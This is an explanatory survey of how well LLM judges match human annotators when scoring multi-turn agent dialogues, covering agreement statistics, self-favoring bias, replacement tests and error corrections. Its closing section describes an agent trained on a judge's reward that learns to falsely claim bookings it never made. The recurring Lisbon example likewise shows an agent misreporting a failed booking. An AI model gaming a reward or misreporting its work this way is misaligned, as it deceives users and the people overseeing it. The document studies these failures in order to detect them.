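| Subasic and colleagues | Match with a scriptwriter's reply in content and style | 30,715 replies, with the judges tested on a subset | 5 | Kappa 0.33 | Correlations of 0.23–0.40 for content, 0.15–0.35 for style | – |
| Harfi and colleagues | Response to an unstated need: pass, partial or fail | 45 replies | At least 3 | Alpha 0.69 | Weighted kappa 0.59 | GPT-5.4 |

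These figures don't rank the studies, because correlations ignore a judge's overall severity and kappas don't.

### Facts and impressions

LLM judges usually match people better on explicit facts than on overall impressions. In one project, King and Flanigan used GPT-5-mini to decide whether each agent message asked the user for information, and its answers agreed with human ones with a kappa of 0.87. They used Gemma 4 31B to rate whole dialogues for naturalness, meaning how easy the agent was to understand and talk to, and its ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.70 with human ones.

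The weighted kappa for coherence was only 0.51. The judge scored coherence by deciding whether each turn followed from the previous ones and whether the turns together led toward a solution, giving a 3 if both were true, a 2 if one was and a 1 if neither was. Gholami and colleagues found a similar gap, with kappas of 0.68 for task success and 0.53 for dialogue quality. The pass/fail checks in *iPrefBench* and *Audio MultiChallenge* gave kappas near 0.9.

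Naturalness is also a matter of impression, but the worst failures in the coding dialogues were obvious enough for a judge to mark down easily. GPT-5 often repeated parts of its hidden instructions to the user. In 23–34% of its dialogues, Devstral 2 Small, an open coding model, never replied to the user.

Wu and colleagues got much higher agreement on criteria that sound just as broad: goal alignment, efficiency, use of information, and checking of results. Their rubrics describe each level of performance for each task. In one task, for example, the agent has to reconcile sales records from three files. It can earn top marks for efficiency by reading all three in a single call, but gets the middle level if it reads the same file twice. The average task has 39 such descriptions. Correlations with human scores ranged from 0.92 for goal alignment to 0.89 for checking results, where people have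 to decide how much checking is enough.

Factual criteria can also be hard to score. Singh and colleagues had LLM judges and human annotators count the turns a voice agent needed to recover after mishearing the customer. On telecom conversations, GPT-4.1's counts averaged 0.42 and GPT-5's averaged 0.93, although any recovery takes at least one turn. The reference annotator's counts averaged 1.67. People also found the count difficult, and for one version of the agent, the three annotators averaged 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9 turns. The scorer has to find where the misunderstanding began and ended, which may be several turns apart.

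And some impressions are fairly easy. In the study by Deng and colleagues, GPT-4o matched people best on empathy, with a correlation of 0.65.

So whether a criterion is factual seems to matter less than whether the rubric specifies what to look for and the evidence is in one place. In the Lisbon dialogue, a judge should spot the wheelchair question more easily than the agent's guess about the date.

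### Ranking agents and scoring single dialogues

A judge can rank agents well even if it scores single dialogues badly. King and Flanigan checked whether the judge scored the same system higher as humans did in every pair of systems whose human scores differed significantly. It did for all 42 pairs on naturalness and for 43 of 51 (84.3%) on coherence, despite the kappa of 0.51.

A small example shows how this happens. People and a judge score five dialogues from each of three booking agents:

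| Agent | Human scores | Average | Judge's scores | Average | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 5, 4, 4 | 4.4 | 4, 3, 5, 3, 3 | 3.6 | 1 |
| B | 4, 3, 3, 4, 3 | 3.4 | 3, 3, 2, 2, 3 | 2.6 | 2 |
| C | 2, 3, 2, 1, 3 | 2.2 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 | 1.4 | 1 |

The judge gets 11 of the 15 scores wrong, and its weighted kappa is 0.55. But its averages are 0.8 too low for every agent, so it ranks the agents correctly and gets the gaps between them right. A developer could safely use it to choose between A and B, but not to select every dialogue that scores below 4 for human review, because it would send 13 dialogues when only 8 need review.

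The ranking is right only because the judge scores all three agents in the same way. Suppose it also favors B's style and adds a point to each of B's scores, making them 4, 4, 3, 3, 4. The judge still matches the human scores on 4 of the 15 dialogues, and its weighted kappa rises to 0.60. But B now ties with A, although people scored A a full point higher than B. Checking agreement on single dialogues would not reveal this error, so a developer who needs a ranking has to test the ranking directly.

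The ranking test in *Dialogue-SWEBench* was also easier than most real comparisons. Twelve systems form 66 pairs, and the test left out the 24 closest pairs on naturalness and the 15 closest on coherence. Developers comparing a new version of an agent with the old one are usually comparing a close pair. Guessing would also get about half the pairs right. On coherence, people gave their highest scores to King and Flanigan's own agent running on GPT-5-mini, while the judge placed it level with or below other agents.

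Rankings also become unreliable when a judge gives nearly every agent top marks. In *T1-Bench*, 11 of the 12 agents averaged between 4.74 and 4.99 out of 5 for coherence. GPT-5.4-nano got 4.74, although it completed only about 7% of tasks on all three attempts, compared with 41% for the most reliable agent. An agent can be coherent and still fail, but differences of a few hundredths of a point are weak evidence of which agent is more coherent. The rubric may have contributed to the clustering, because it described only two of the five levels.

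### Does human agreement set a ceiling?

LLM judges tend to match people best where people agree with one another. Subasic and colleagues grouped replies by how many of the five annotators gave the most common score, then measured how well LLM judges agreed with that score:

| Annotators who agreed | Judge using a five-point scale | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
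| 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All 5 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

Part of this pattern is unavoidable. Replies that divide people are probably harder for a judge to score too, but a score that only two of five annotators chose is also a poor reference, so even an excellent judge would often give a different score.

The results from Deng and colleagues allow a stricter test. Spearman's correction for noise implies that even a perfect judge can't have a correlation with human scores above the square root of their reliability. Treating the published ICCs as the reliability of the three annotators' average gives these limits:

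| Quality | Reliability of the human average | Highest possible correlation | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Respectful tone | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Specificity and engagement | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Ethical guidance | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.34 |

The limits are almost the same for all four qualities, but the judge's results differ widely. In Deng and colleagues' data, annotators agreed about as well on ethical guidance as on tone. This doesn't support their claim that people agree less about ethical judgments, which would explain the judge's weak result for ethical guidance. With only 70 dialogues, the 95% interval around 0.34 runs from about 0.11 to 0.53, but even its upper end is far below 0.83. Noise in the human scores therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

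*T1-Bench* provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Its annotators agreed with each other slightly more on coherence than on helpfulness, but the judge's scores followed theirs slightly more closely on helpfulness.

Agreement between two people isn't a firm upper limit either. In Xiong and colleagues' study, the judge agreed with people on 83% of checks, while pairs of annotators agreed on 79%. This can happen when the judge makes fewer mistakes than a typical annotator. Suppose each annotator is right on 88% of checks and the judge on 94%, and their errors are independent. Two annotators will then agree on 79% of checks, and an annotator and the judge on 83%.

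### How a validation study can flatter the judge

The same figures could also arise without a more accurate judge, because Xiong and colleagues showed their annotators the judge's written evidence for each check. Suppose the judge and the annotators are each 88% accurate, but the annotators simply accept the judge's verdict on one check in five. An annotator and the judge will again agree on 83% of checks, and two annotators on 80%. Nobody can tell from these results whether the judge was more accurate or merely persuasive. Hiding the judge's reasons until the annotators have finished avoids the problem.

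Averaging scores before comparing them can exaggerate a judge's agreement with people even more. Singh and colleagues averaged each of their ten measures over many conversations, then correlated the human averages with the judge's. On retail conversations, the correlations were 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5. This shows that people and judges both score turn efficiency high and user experience low on average, which a judge could do without being able to tell a good conversation from a bad one.

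One of the ten measures, recovery, also has an outsized effect on the correlations. It counts turns and averaged 2.5 for the human annotator in retail, while the other nine averages are all below 1. Without recovery, the correlations fall to about 0.70 and 0.76. On telecom conversations, they were only 0.30 and 0.59 even with all ten measures. The judges therefore only partly followed the same relative trends as people.

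*ClawTrack* has a milder form of the problem. Wu and colleagues compare the judge's kappa of 0.85 with the annotators' 0.87 and conclude that the judge performs about as well as one person. But they compared the judge with the average of three people's scores, which is less noisy than any one person's scores. A fairer test would compare each annotator with the average of the other two, and the judge with that same average.

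Agreement percentages that aren't corrected for chance also overstate how well a judge matches human scores. The 83% agreement in Xiong's study corresponds to a kappa of only 0.63, and the 93% for the yes/no judge in the table from Subasic and colleagues has no such correction.

Treating one annotator's scores as correct makes the result depend on which annotator was chosen. Singh and colleagues had three annotators but compared the judges with only the first. One of their measures is whether the voice agent achieved the customer's goal despite mishearing something. For one version of the retail agent, GPT-4.1's average score on this measure works out to about 0.44. That is far more lenient than the first annotator's 0.20 and the third's 0.26, but stricter than the second's 0.65.

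These human scores also show signs of errors. Some of the annotators' average recall scores exceed 1, which is impossible because recall is the share of relevant events that the agent handled. The third annotator's retail averages are identical for all three versions of the agent.

Choosing the sample by the judge's own scores, as Harfi and colleagues did, can mislead in another way. Suppose a judge fails 100 of 1,000 booking dialogues and passes the other 900. People would agree with 80 of the fails, and would also fail 45 of the dialogues that the judge passed. The judge therefore catches 80 of the 125 bad dialogues, or 64%. Now suppose the developer checks all 100 fails but only 100 of the passes:

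| | All 1,000 dialogues | Balanced sample of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad dialogues | 125 | 85 |
| Bad dialogues the judge catches | 80 | 80 |
| Share caught | 64% | 94% |
| Raw agreement | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The judge missed 45 bad dialogues, but the balanced sample contains only 5 of them, so the judge seems to miss almost none. To correct this, the developer has to count each sampled pass nine times when calculating the results.

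Results can also look too good when a judge is tuned and tested on the same kind of conversation. Subasic and colleagues trained a random forest, a machine-learning method, to predict human content scores from LLM judges' scores and several measures of text similarity. Its predictions correlated with human scores at 0.63 on held-out data from the same collection, but only at 0.23 and 0.32 on two other collections. A simpler linear formula had a slightly lower correlation on the held-out data, at 0.59, but much higher correlations on the other two collections, at 0.50 and 0.58.

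### Leniency and severity

A judge can be too harsh on one criterion and too generous on another, even in the same conversations. These are the averages from the telecom conversations in the voice-agent study:

| Measure | Human annotator | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety with irreversible actions | 0.993 | 0.199 | 0.186 |
| Safety recall | 0.860 | 0.187 | 0.204 |
| Goal achieved despite misheard speech | 0.051 | 0.270 | 0.317 |
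| User experience | 0.220 | 0.440 | 0.429 |
| Turn efficiency | 0.875 | 0.963 | 0.985 |

Singh and colleagues think the judges' safety scores were low because the judges didn't count safety events that people recorded. The choice of annotator doesn't explain the gap, since all three gave average safety scores of at least 0.78 for every version of the telecom agent. The gap was much smaller in retail, where the annotator averaged 0.69 for safety with irreversible actions and the judges averaged 0.51 and 0.43.

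Adding the same amount to all of a judge's scores can't correct this pattern, because it would inflate the user-experience scores further. Each criterion needs its own comparison with human scores. A correction that works for retail may also fail for telecom.

Judges also differ in severity, as the audit of essay raters found. When Deng and colleagues scored the same dialogues with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, the weakest chatbot averaged 4.3 out of 10 with GPT-4o and 2.9 with Gemini. Both judges ranked the five chatbots in the same order, so the difference would matter only to someone using a fixed pass mark.

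### Favoring the judge's own model family

A judge that scores models from its own family too high can change a ranking, as in the second version of the booking example. Deng and colleagues checked for this bias because GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the chatbots. GPT-4o came first under both judges, leading the runner-up by 0.52 points when it was the judge and by 0.51 when Gemini was. The gap between GPT-4o's scores and the human scores was also about the same for its own dialogues as for the other chatbots'. These results are good evidence against a large bias, but the 70 dialogues included only about 14 for each of the five chatbots, too few to rule out a small one.

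*ClawTrack* is harder to assess because Claude Opus 4.8 was both the judge and one of the agents it scored. It also wrote the first version of the rubrics for 280 of the 320 tasks, using experts' rubrics for the other 40 as examples. In the main test of 20 agents, it received the highest average process score (0.670), followed by Claude Opus 4.7 (0.660) and GPT-5.5 (0.637).

Wu and colleagues had three other models, none of them Claude, rescore the same work. The correlations between pairs of judges averaged 0.81, so the judges broadly agreed about which work was good. But if a judge added 0.03 to one agent's scores, the correlation would hardly change, even though 0.03 would be enough to decide first place. Comparing each agent's average score under every judge would be a better test. This kind of check revealed GPT-5.5's shrinking lead in *ProactBench*.

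In *T1-Bench*, Gemma 4 26B judged the conversations, played the user and was one of the agents. It gave itself 4.89 for helpfulness and 4.97 for coherence. Most of the other agents also scored near 5, so these scores can't show whether Gemma favored itself.

### Missing context

Some disagreements arise because the judge and the annotators have different information. If the log of tool calls were missing from the Lisbon dialogue, the transcript would show only a satisfied traveler and an agent confirming a booking, and the judge would have no evidence that the booking had failed. Cutting a dialogue into pieces can also hide earlier tool results from the judge, as in *ToolTurns*.

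Missing context may also explain the weak results that Subasic and colleagues report. Their annotators compared each reply with the scriptwriter's original, but their LLM judges, described as reference-free, apparently never saw it. The best LLM judge had a correlation of 0.40 with human content scores. A simple measure of how close each reply was in meaning to the original reached 0.58, probably because it used the same reference as the annotators.

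Subasic and colleagues found that giving the judge exactly the same instructions as the annotators worked less well than using prompts written specially for the judge. Asking the judge for an explanation didn't reliably help. For content, it reduced the yes/no judge's correlation with human scores from 0.40 to 0.23 and barely changed the result on the five-point scale.

Transcribing a voice conversation loses information. The judge in Xiong and colleagues' study read a transcript with no notes on how the speech sounded, so it could not consider tone or volume. In the voice-agent study, the speech recognizer often got names, phone numbers and email addresses wrong. The annotators could see what the customer had meant because they had the ideal conversation beside the real one. A judge reading only the transcript might accept a wrong email address that looks valid.

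The missing information can also be a rule that experienced staff take for granted. When a telecom customer's SIM card is locked, the safe response is often to transfer the customer to a person. The annotators could recognize this from the situation, but the LLM judges sometimes credited the agent for handing over a risky decision and sometimes penalized it for leaving the task unfinished. Singh and colleagues think this inconsistency accounts for part of the gap in safety scores. The rubric could list the situations in which a transfer earns full marks.

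## When can a judge replace human annotators, and how is its error corrected?

In *ProactBench*, the weighted kappa between the judge and the raters' majority verdict was 0.59. That figure alone isn't enough to tell whether the judge could replace a rater, because another human rater would also have disagreed with the majority some of the time.

How often a person disagrees with the majority depends on the task. Suppose three annotators vote pass or fail on each dialogue, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A fourth, equally accurate annotator would match their majority vote on only 74% of dialogues. If all four were right 95% of the time, the fourth would match it on 94%. A judge that matches the vote on 85% of dialogues therefore does better than a fourth annotator in the first case and much worse in the second.

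### Leaving out one annotator at a time

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. Suppose three human annotators, Ana, Ben and Cleo, and an LLM judge have each scored the same 100 booking dialogues for proactiveness.

1. Leave out Ana, so that Ben's and Cleo's scores become the reference.
2. For each dialogue, check whether Ana or the judge comes closer to the reference. Say the judge is closer on 20 dialogues, Ana is closer on 25, and they tie on 55. The judge does at least as well as Ana on 75% of dialogues, and Ana does at least as well as the judge on 80%.
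3. Subtract a margin from Ana's figure, because the judge is much cheaper. With a margin of 0.20, the judge has to beat 0.60. A t-test shows that its 0.75 is unlikely to exceed 0.60 by chance (p = 0.014), so the judge wins against Ana.
4. Repeat with Ben left out, then Cleo, and correct for having run three tests. If the other two p-values are 0.004 and 0.30, the judge also wins against Ben but not against Cleo.
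5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of annotators the judge wins against. The judge passes if this is at least 0.5, and here it is 0.67.

To win in this sense, the judge only has to be not much worse than the person, and the margin sets how much worse is acceptable. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. With a margin of 0.1, the judge would no longer win against Ana (p = 0.23) and would fail the test. In Calderon and colleagues' data, almost every judge passed with margins above 0.3 and almost all failed with margins below 0.05, so developers should choose the margin before they see the results.

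The test can give quite different results from simple agreement. GPT-4o matched the majority label on only 38% of items in a word-association task with 16 categories, but it passed because people often disagreed too. On MT-Bench, where experts compared pairs of chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% of items but didn't win against any of the three experts, even with a more generous margin. None of the six models passed on MT-Bench with a plain prompt. These were 2024 models, so newer ones may do better.

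A judge can also pass because it often gives the most common score. On the SummEval news summaries, people gave a 5 for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B gave a similar share of 5s and passed on that criterion, although its scores over all four criteria correlated only 0.12 with the human scores. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare scores more weight to reduce this problem.

Another version of the test, for teams that trust a single expert, measures whether the judge or less expert annotators come closer to the expert's scores. A company whose head of customer service has the final say could use it to check whether the judge predicts that person's verdicts as well as the rest of the staff do.

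### Swapping one score in a panel

The Alternative Annotator Test requires each annotator to have scored many items, ideally at least 30. In the travel-agent study, most annotators scored only 10 to 15 dialogues. ALTRA-TEST, which Omar and colleagues published in November 2026, requires at least three human scores for each dialogue, but different people can score different dialogues.

1. Draw a new sample of dialogues at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, until it is as large as the original. This is called a bootstrap sample.
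2. For each dialogue in the sample, draw three human scores. Together these form the human panel.
3. Replace one of the three scores, chosen at random, with the judge's. This gives the mixed panel.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for both panels. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha, then add a margin.
5. Repeat a few hundred times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the samples.

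The margin is

margin = c × (3 / k) × (1 − α_human)

where k is the number of scores in each panel and c is normally 0.1. With panels of three, the judge may therefore increase disagreement by up to a tenth. Here are three possible bootstrap samples:

| Sample | Human alpha | Mixed alpha | Difference | Margin | Difference + margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.01 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
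| 2 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.045 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.59 | −0.05 | 0.036 | −0.014 |

The judge fails if more than 5% of the samples look like the third sample. With more dialogues, the samples vary less, so a good judge is less likely to fail by chance.

Omar and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. With 200 items, it accepted 98% of the judges that were more accurate than the simulated people and about 1% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the more accurate judges. When labels had only two options, it accepted only 82% of the more accurate judges even with 200 items, so a rubric of pass/fail checks will need more dialogues.

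The margin grows as people disagree more, so a judge that scores at random can pass when people hardly agree at all. In simulations, such a judge passed in 62% to 92% of runs when human alpha was below 0.05, but never when alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. The researchers therefore advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

### How often do judges pass?

Omar and colleagues ran ALTRA-TEST with 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every format, so they tested 201 model-dataset pairs. Judges passed in 71 pairs (35%) with the default prompt and in 95 (47%) with the best of up to five prompts for each pair. The second figure is probably a little too high, because trying several prompts gives a judge several chances to pass by luck.

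The results depended heavily on the task. All 11 text models passed when rating the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed when rating how persuasive an argument was. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful judge, passed on 16 of 20 datasets with its best prompt, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17. Judges that passed with 300 items had usually already passed with about 100.

Only two of the datasets consist of conversations, and neither includes ratings of planning or proactiveness. One contains ratings of how safe chatbot conversations are, and the other contains ratings of how abusive users are toward chatbots. With their best prompts, 4 of 11 models passed on the first dataset and 3 of 11 on the second. Human agreement on the safety ratings was 0.20, right at the recommended minimum. When the researchers repeated the safety test separately for 13 demographic groups of annotators,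 three of the four passing models narrowly failed with Latinx annotators.

The two tests gave the same verdict in 68 of the 94 cases where both could be run. On a dataset about irony, ALTRA-TEST accepted nine judges and the older test accepted none. Most datasets have no correct answers to show which test is right, but an image-classification dataset does. On that dataset, ALTRA-TEST accepted 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This is encouraging, but scoring proactiveness is much less clear-cut than classifying images.

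### Correcting a pass rate

A judge that fails these tests can still be useful if the developer knows how often it is wrong. Suppose a judge passes 600 of 1,000 booking dialogues. Its sensitivity, the share of good dialogues that it passes, is 0.95. Its specificity, the share of bad dialogues that it fails, is 0.70. The true pass rate is then

true rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

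which gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1), or about 46%. To check this, suppose 462 of the dialogues are good and 538 are bad. The judge passes about 439 of the good ones and 161 of the bad ones, which makes 600.

The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges and shows how to calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. Those rates come from a calibration set, a sample of dialogues that both people and the judge have scored.

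Without correction, this judge overrates any agent whose true pass rate is below about 86% and underrates any agent above that. It also understates the differences between agents, because a real improvement of 10 points raises the pass rate it reports by only 6.5 points.

The correction needs many human labels to be precise. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labeled responses narrow the confidence interval to less than 10 points. But in that example the judge passes 30% of all responses and wrongly passes 30% of the bad ones, so the corrected rate is zero. By the same formula, the booking agent would need about 500 labels for an interval that narrow, split evenly between good and bad dialogues, even if the judge scored an unlimited number of other dialogues.

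### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference is a simpler correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic version:

corrected rate = judge's pass rate − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict)

The average covers only the dialogues that people have scored. If people pass 91 of 200 randomly chosen dialogues and the judge passes 119 of the same 200, the judge is too lenient by 14 percentage points. If the judge passes 60% of all dialogues, subtracting 14 points gives a corrected pass rate of 46%. The same subtraction works for scores from 1 to 5.

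The choice of method affects the precision of the result. These are the approximate margins of error for the booking agent, using 200 human-scored dialogues and 1,000 others that only the judge has scored:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human scores alone, ignoring the judge | ±6.9 points |
| Correcting with sensitivity and specificity | ±9.1 points |
| Subtracting the average error | ±6.4 points |
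| Subtracting it, with the judge's influence tuned | ±5.5 points |

When the judge's verdicts predict human ones poorly, the tuned version relies on them less. Correcting with sensitivity and specificity does worse than ignoring the judge, so it makes little sense when people have already scored a random sample of the agent's dialogues. Its advantage is that it still works when the mix of good and bad dialogues changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

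Some scores need an extra step because annotators label smaller units than the score covers. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search engines, where people label single documents but each score covers a whole query. A similar mismatch arises when annotators label single turns but the developer reports scores for whole dialogues.

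### Can error rates carry over to another agent?

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them for every new agent can produce badly wrong results.

Suppose the developer measured the judge's error rates on the old booking agent, whose true pass rate is 46%. The new agent is worse, at 40%, but its failures are more convincing, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.50. The judge now passes 68% of dialogues, up from 60%. Correcting this with the old error rates gives 58%. The true pass rate fell by 6 points, but the corrected rate rose by 12, more than the 8-point rise in the raw rate.

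Fiedler summarizes a judge's quality as J, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A J of 0 means the judge's verdicts carry no information. Reusing error rates creates a bias proportional to 1/J, so reuse is riskiest with weak judges.

Fiedler tested whether J differs between the models being graded by having two judges grade answers to exam questions. On math, Gemma 4 31B's J was 0.64 for one model's answers and 0.67 for another's. On biology, Mistral Large's J was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other, and a comparison that used the same error rates for both models favored the wrong one with high confidence.

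Fiedler advises developers to measure J separately for each model and report it with a confidence interval. This requires human labels for every model, so it saves much less labeling than reusing one measurement of J across models.

### How many dialogues should people score?

The corrections so far use whatever human scores a developer has. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, instead calculates in advance how many human scores are needed. In this design, called two-stage sampling, the judge scores every dialogue and people score a random subset. The estimate is the judge's average, corrected using the dialogues that both have scored. Because the developer controls which dialogues people see, the correction is valid even if the judge is poor, though a poor judge saves less work.

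The number of human-scored dialogues, n, follows from

N / n* = 1 + (N/n − 1) × (1 − R²)

where N is the number of dialogues the judge scores and n* is the number people would have to score without a judge. R² is the share of variation in human scores that the judge's scores predict. In Kim's main example, n* is 200, N is 2,000 and R² is 0.70, so people need to score only 65 dialogues.

An R² of 0.70 requires a correlation of about 0.84 between the judge's scores and the human ones, which is higher than most dialogue judges reach. The same formula with the correlations that Deng and colleagues found for empathy and ethical guidance gives much smaller savings:

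| Correlation with human scores | R² | Dialogues people must score, instead of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.70 | 65 |
| 0.65 (empathy) | 0.42 | 121 |
| 0.34 (ethical guidance) | 0.12 | 179 |

Having the judge score more dialogues reduces the number people must score, but only up to a point. With an R² of 0.70, people would still have to score 60 dialogues even if the judge scored millions.

Human annotators can also concentrate on the dialogues that the judge handles badly. Kim's example has two groups of 500 items, with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. In the best plan, annotators score 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Scoring the same share of both groups would take about 101, so the saving is modest. Either way, the human scores need weights that reflect each dialogue's chance of selection.

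The biggest practical risk is an overoptimistic pilot study. If a developer plans for an R² of 0.70 but the real figure is 0.42, those 65 dialogues give the same precision as 110 human-scored dialogues without a judge, instead of the intended 200. Kim's method also assumes a single human rater whose scores are correct, and Kim notes that multi-turn dialogues need further work.

### Correcting single scores

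All of these methods correct averages, so a developer can't use them to find which of the 600 passes are wrong. Predicting human scores for single dialogues requires a model trained on annotators' answers.

*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) was an early example. An LLM answers each question in a rubric, and the method keeps the probability the LLM gives to every possible answer, not just its top choice. A small neural network then uses these probabilities to predict each annotator's scores. Part of the network is shared across annotators and part is specific to each one, so it can learn that one annotator is stricter than another or cares more about brevity.

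In tests on conversations where people used an AI system to find information, the method used nine questions to predict annotators' overall satisfaction on a 4-point scale. Its typical error was under half a point, about half that of the uncorrected LLM. However, it needs past scores from the annotators whose opinions it predicts, and those annotators may not represent future users.

Later work has also tried to predict when a judge is likely to be wrong. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trains a separate model for each combination of judge, task and criterion. Each model estimates the probability that the judge's score will fall within a set distance of a human expert's. A developer could use these estimates to decide which dialogues to have people grade.

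A learned correction can lose accuracy on new kinds of conversation, as Subasic and colleagues' random forest did, so it needs to be tested on dialogues from the agent it will score.

### Shared mistakes and changing judges

A judge can pass a replacement test by making the same mistakes as people. If annotators skim the tool log and believe the Lisbon agent's claim that it booked two seats, a judge that also believes it will agree with them. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect shared errors. In their simulations, the test accepted nearly all of the more accurate judges when they shared people's bias, but only 91% when they avoided it. The statistical corrections have the same weakness because they treat human verdicts as the truth. Checking the reservation database will catch a false booking claim, but there is no such record for proactiveness.

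Both the judge and the agent can also change after a successful test. In Sunkavalli's audit of essay raters, updates shifted the judges' scores, so a judge that passed a test may be less reliable after an update. A developer can guard against this with two sets of human-scored dialogues. The first stays fixed, and each new version of the judge scores it again. Because the dialogues and human scores are the same, any change in the judge's scores beyond the usual variation between runs comes from the update. The second is a fresh random sample from each new agent, which can reveal failures that the old dialogues didn't contain.

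A second judge can help, particularly one from a different model family. Calderon and colleagues found that combining several models and prompts did no better than adding a few scored examples to one judge's prompt. Omar and colleagues took a majority vote over three prompts for the same model and got slightly more passes, 83 out of 201 compared with 71 for the default prompt. A second judge is probably more useful as a warning. If its scores stop rising and falling with the first judge's, people should look at the dialogues where the two disagree. But agreement between judges doesn't prove they are right, because both may score the same false booking claim as true.

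### When the score becomes a reward

Jiang and colleagues used a judge's scores to train an agent. Training this way makes the judge's errors more harmful, because the agent can learn to produce bad dialogues that the judge scores highly.

Suppose that before the agent is trained, the judge passes 30% of bad dialogues, mostly ones in which the agent politely claims to have made a booking that doesn't exist. Training rewards these false claims more than honest admissions of failure, so the agent makes more of them. If the judge ends up passing 80% of bad dialogues, its overall pass rate rises from 60% to 87%, although the true rate is still 46%. Correcting the new rate with the sensitivity and specificity measured before training gives 88%, which is still far from the true rate.

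A replacement test run before training wouldn't have revealed this problem, because those dialogues came from an agent that hadn't yet learned to exploit the judge. People need to score a random sample of the trained agent's dialogues, and the developer shouldn't use those scores in training. A sample of 50 dialogues would give a margin of error of about 14 points, enough to detect the gap between 87% and 46% but not a gap of 5 points. The annotators also need to see the tool results, or the agent's false claims may fool them too.

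Between human reviews, a second judge whose scores are not used in the reward can check the agent more cheaply. If the first judge's scores keep rising while the second's stay flat, the agent may be learning to exploit the first judge's weaknesses. The developer should then stop training until people have read some of the new dialogues.
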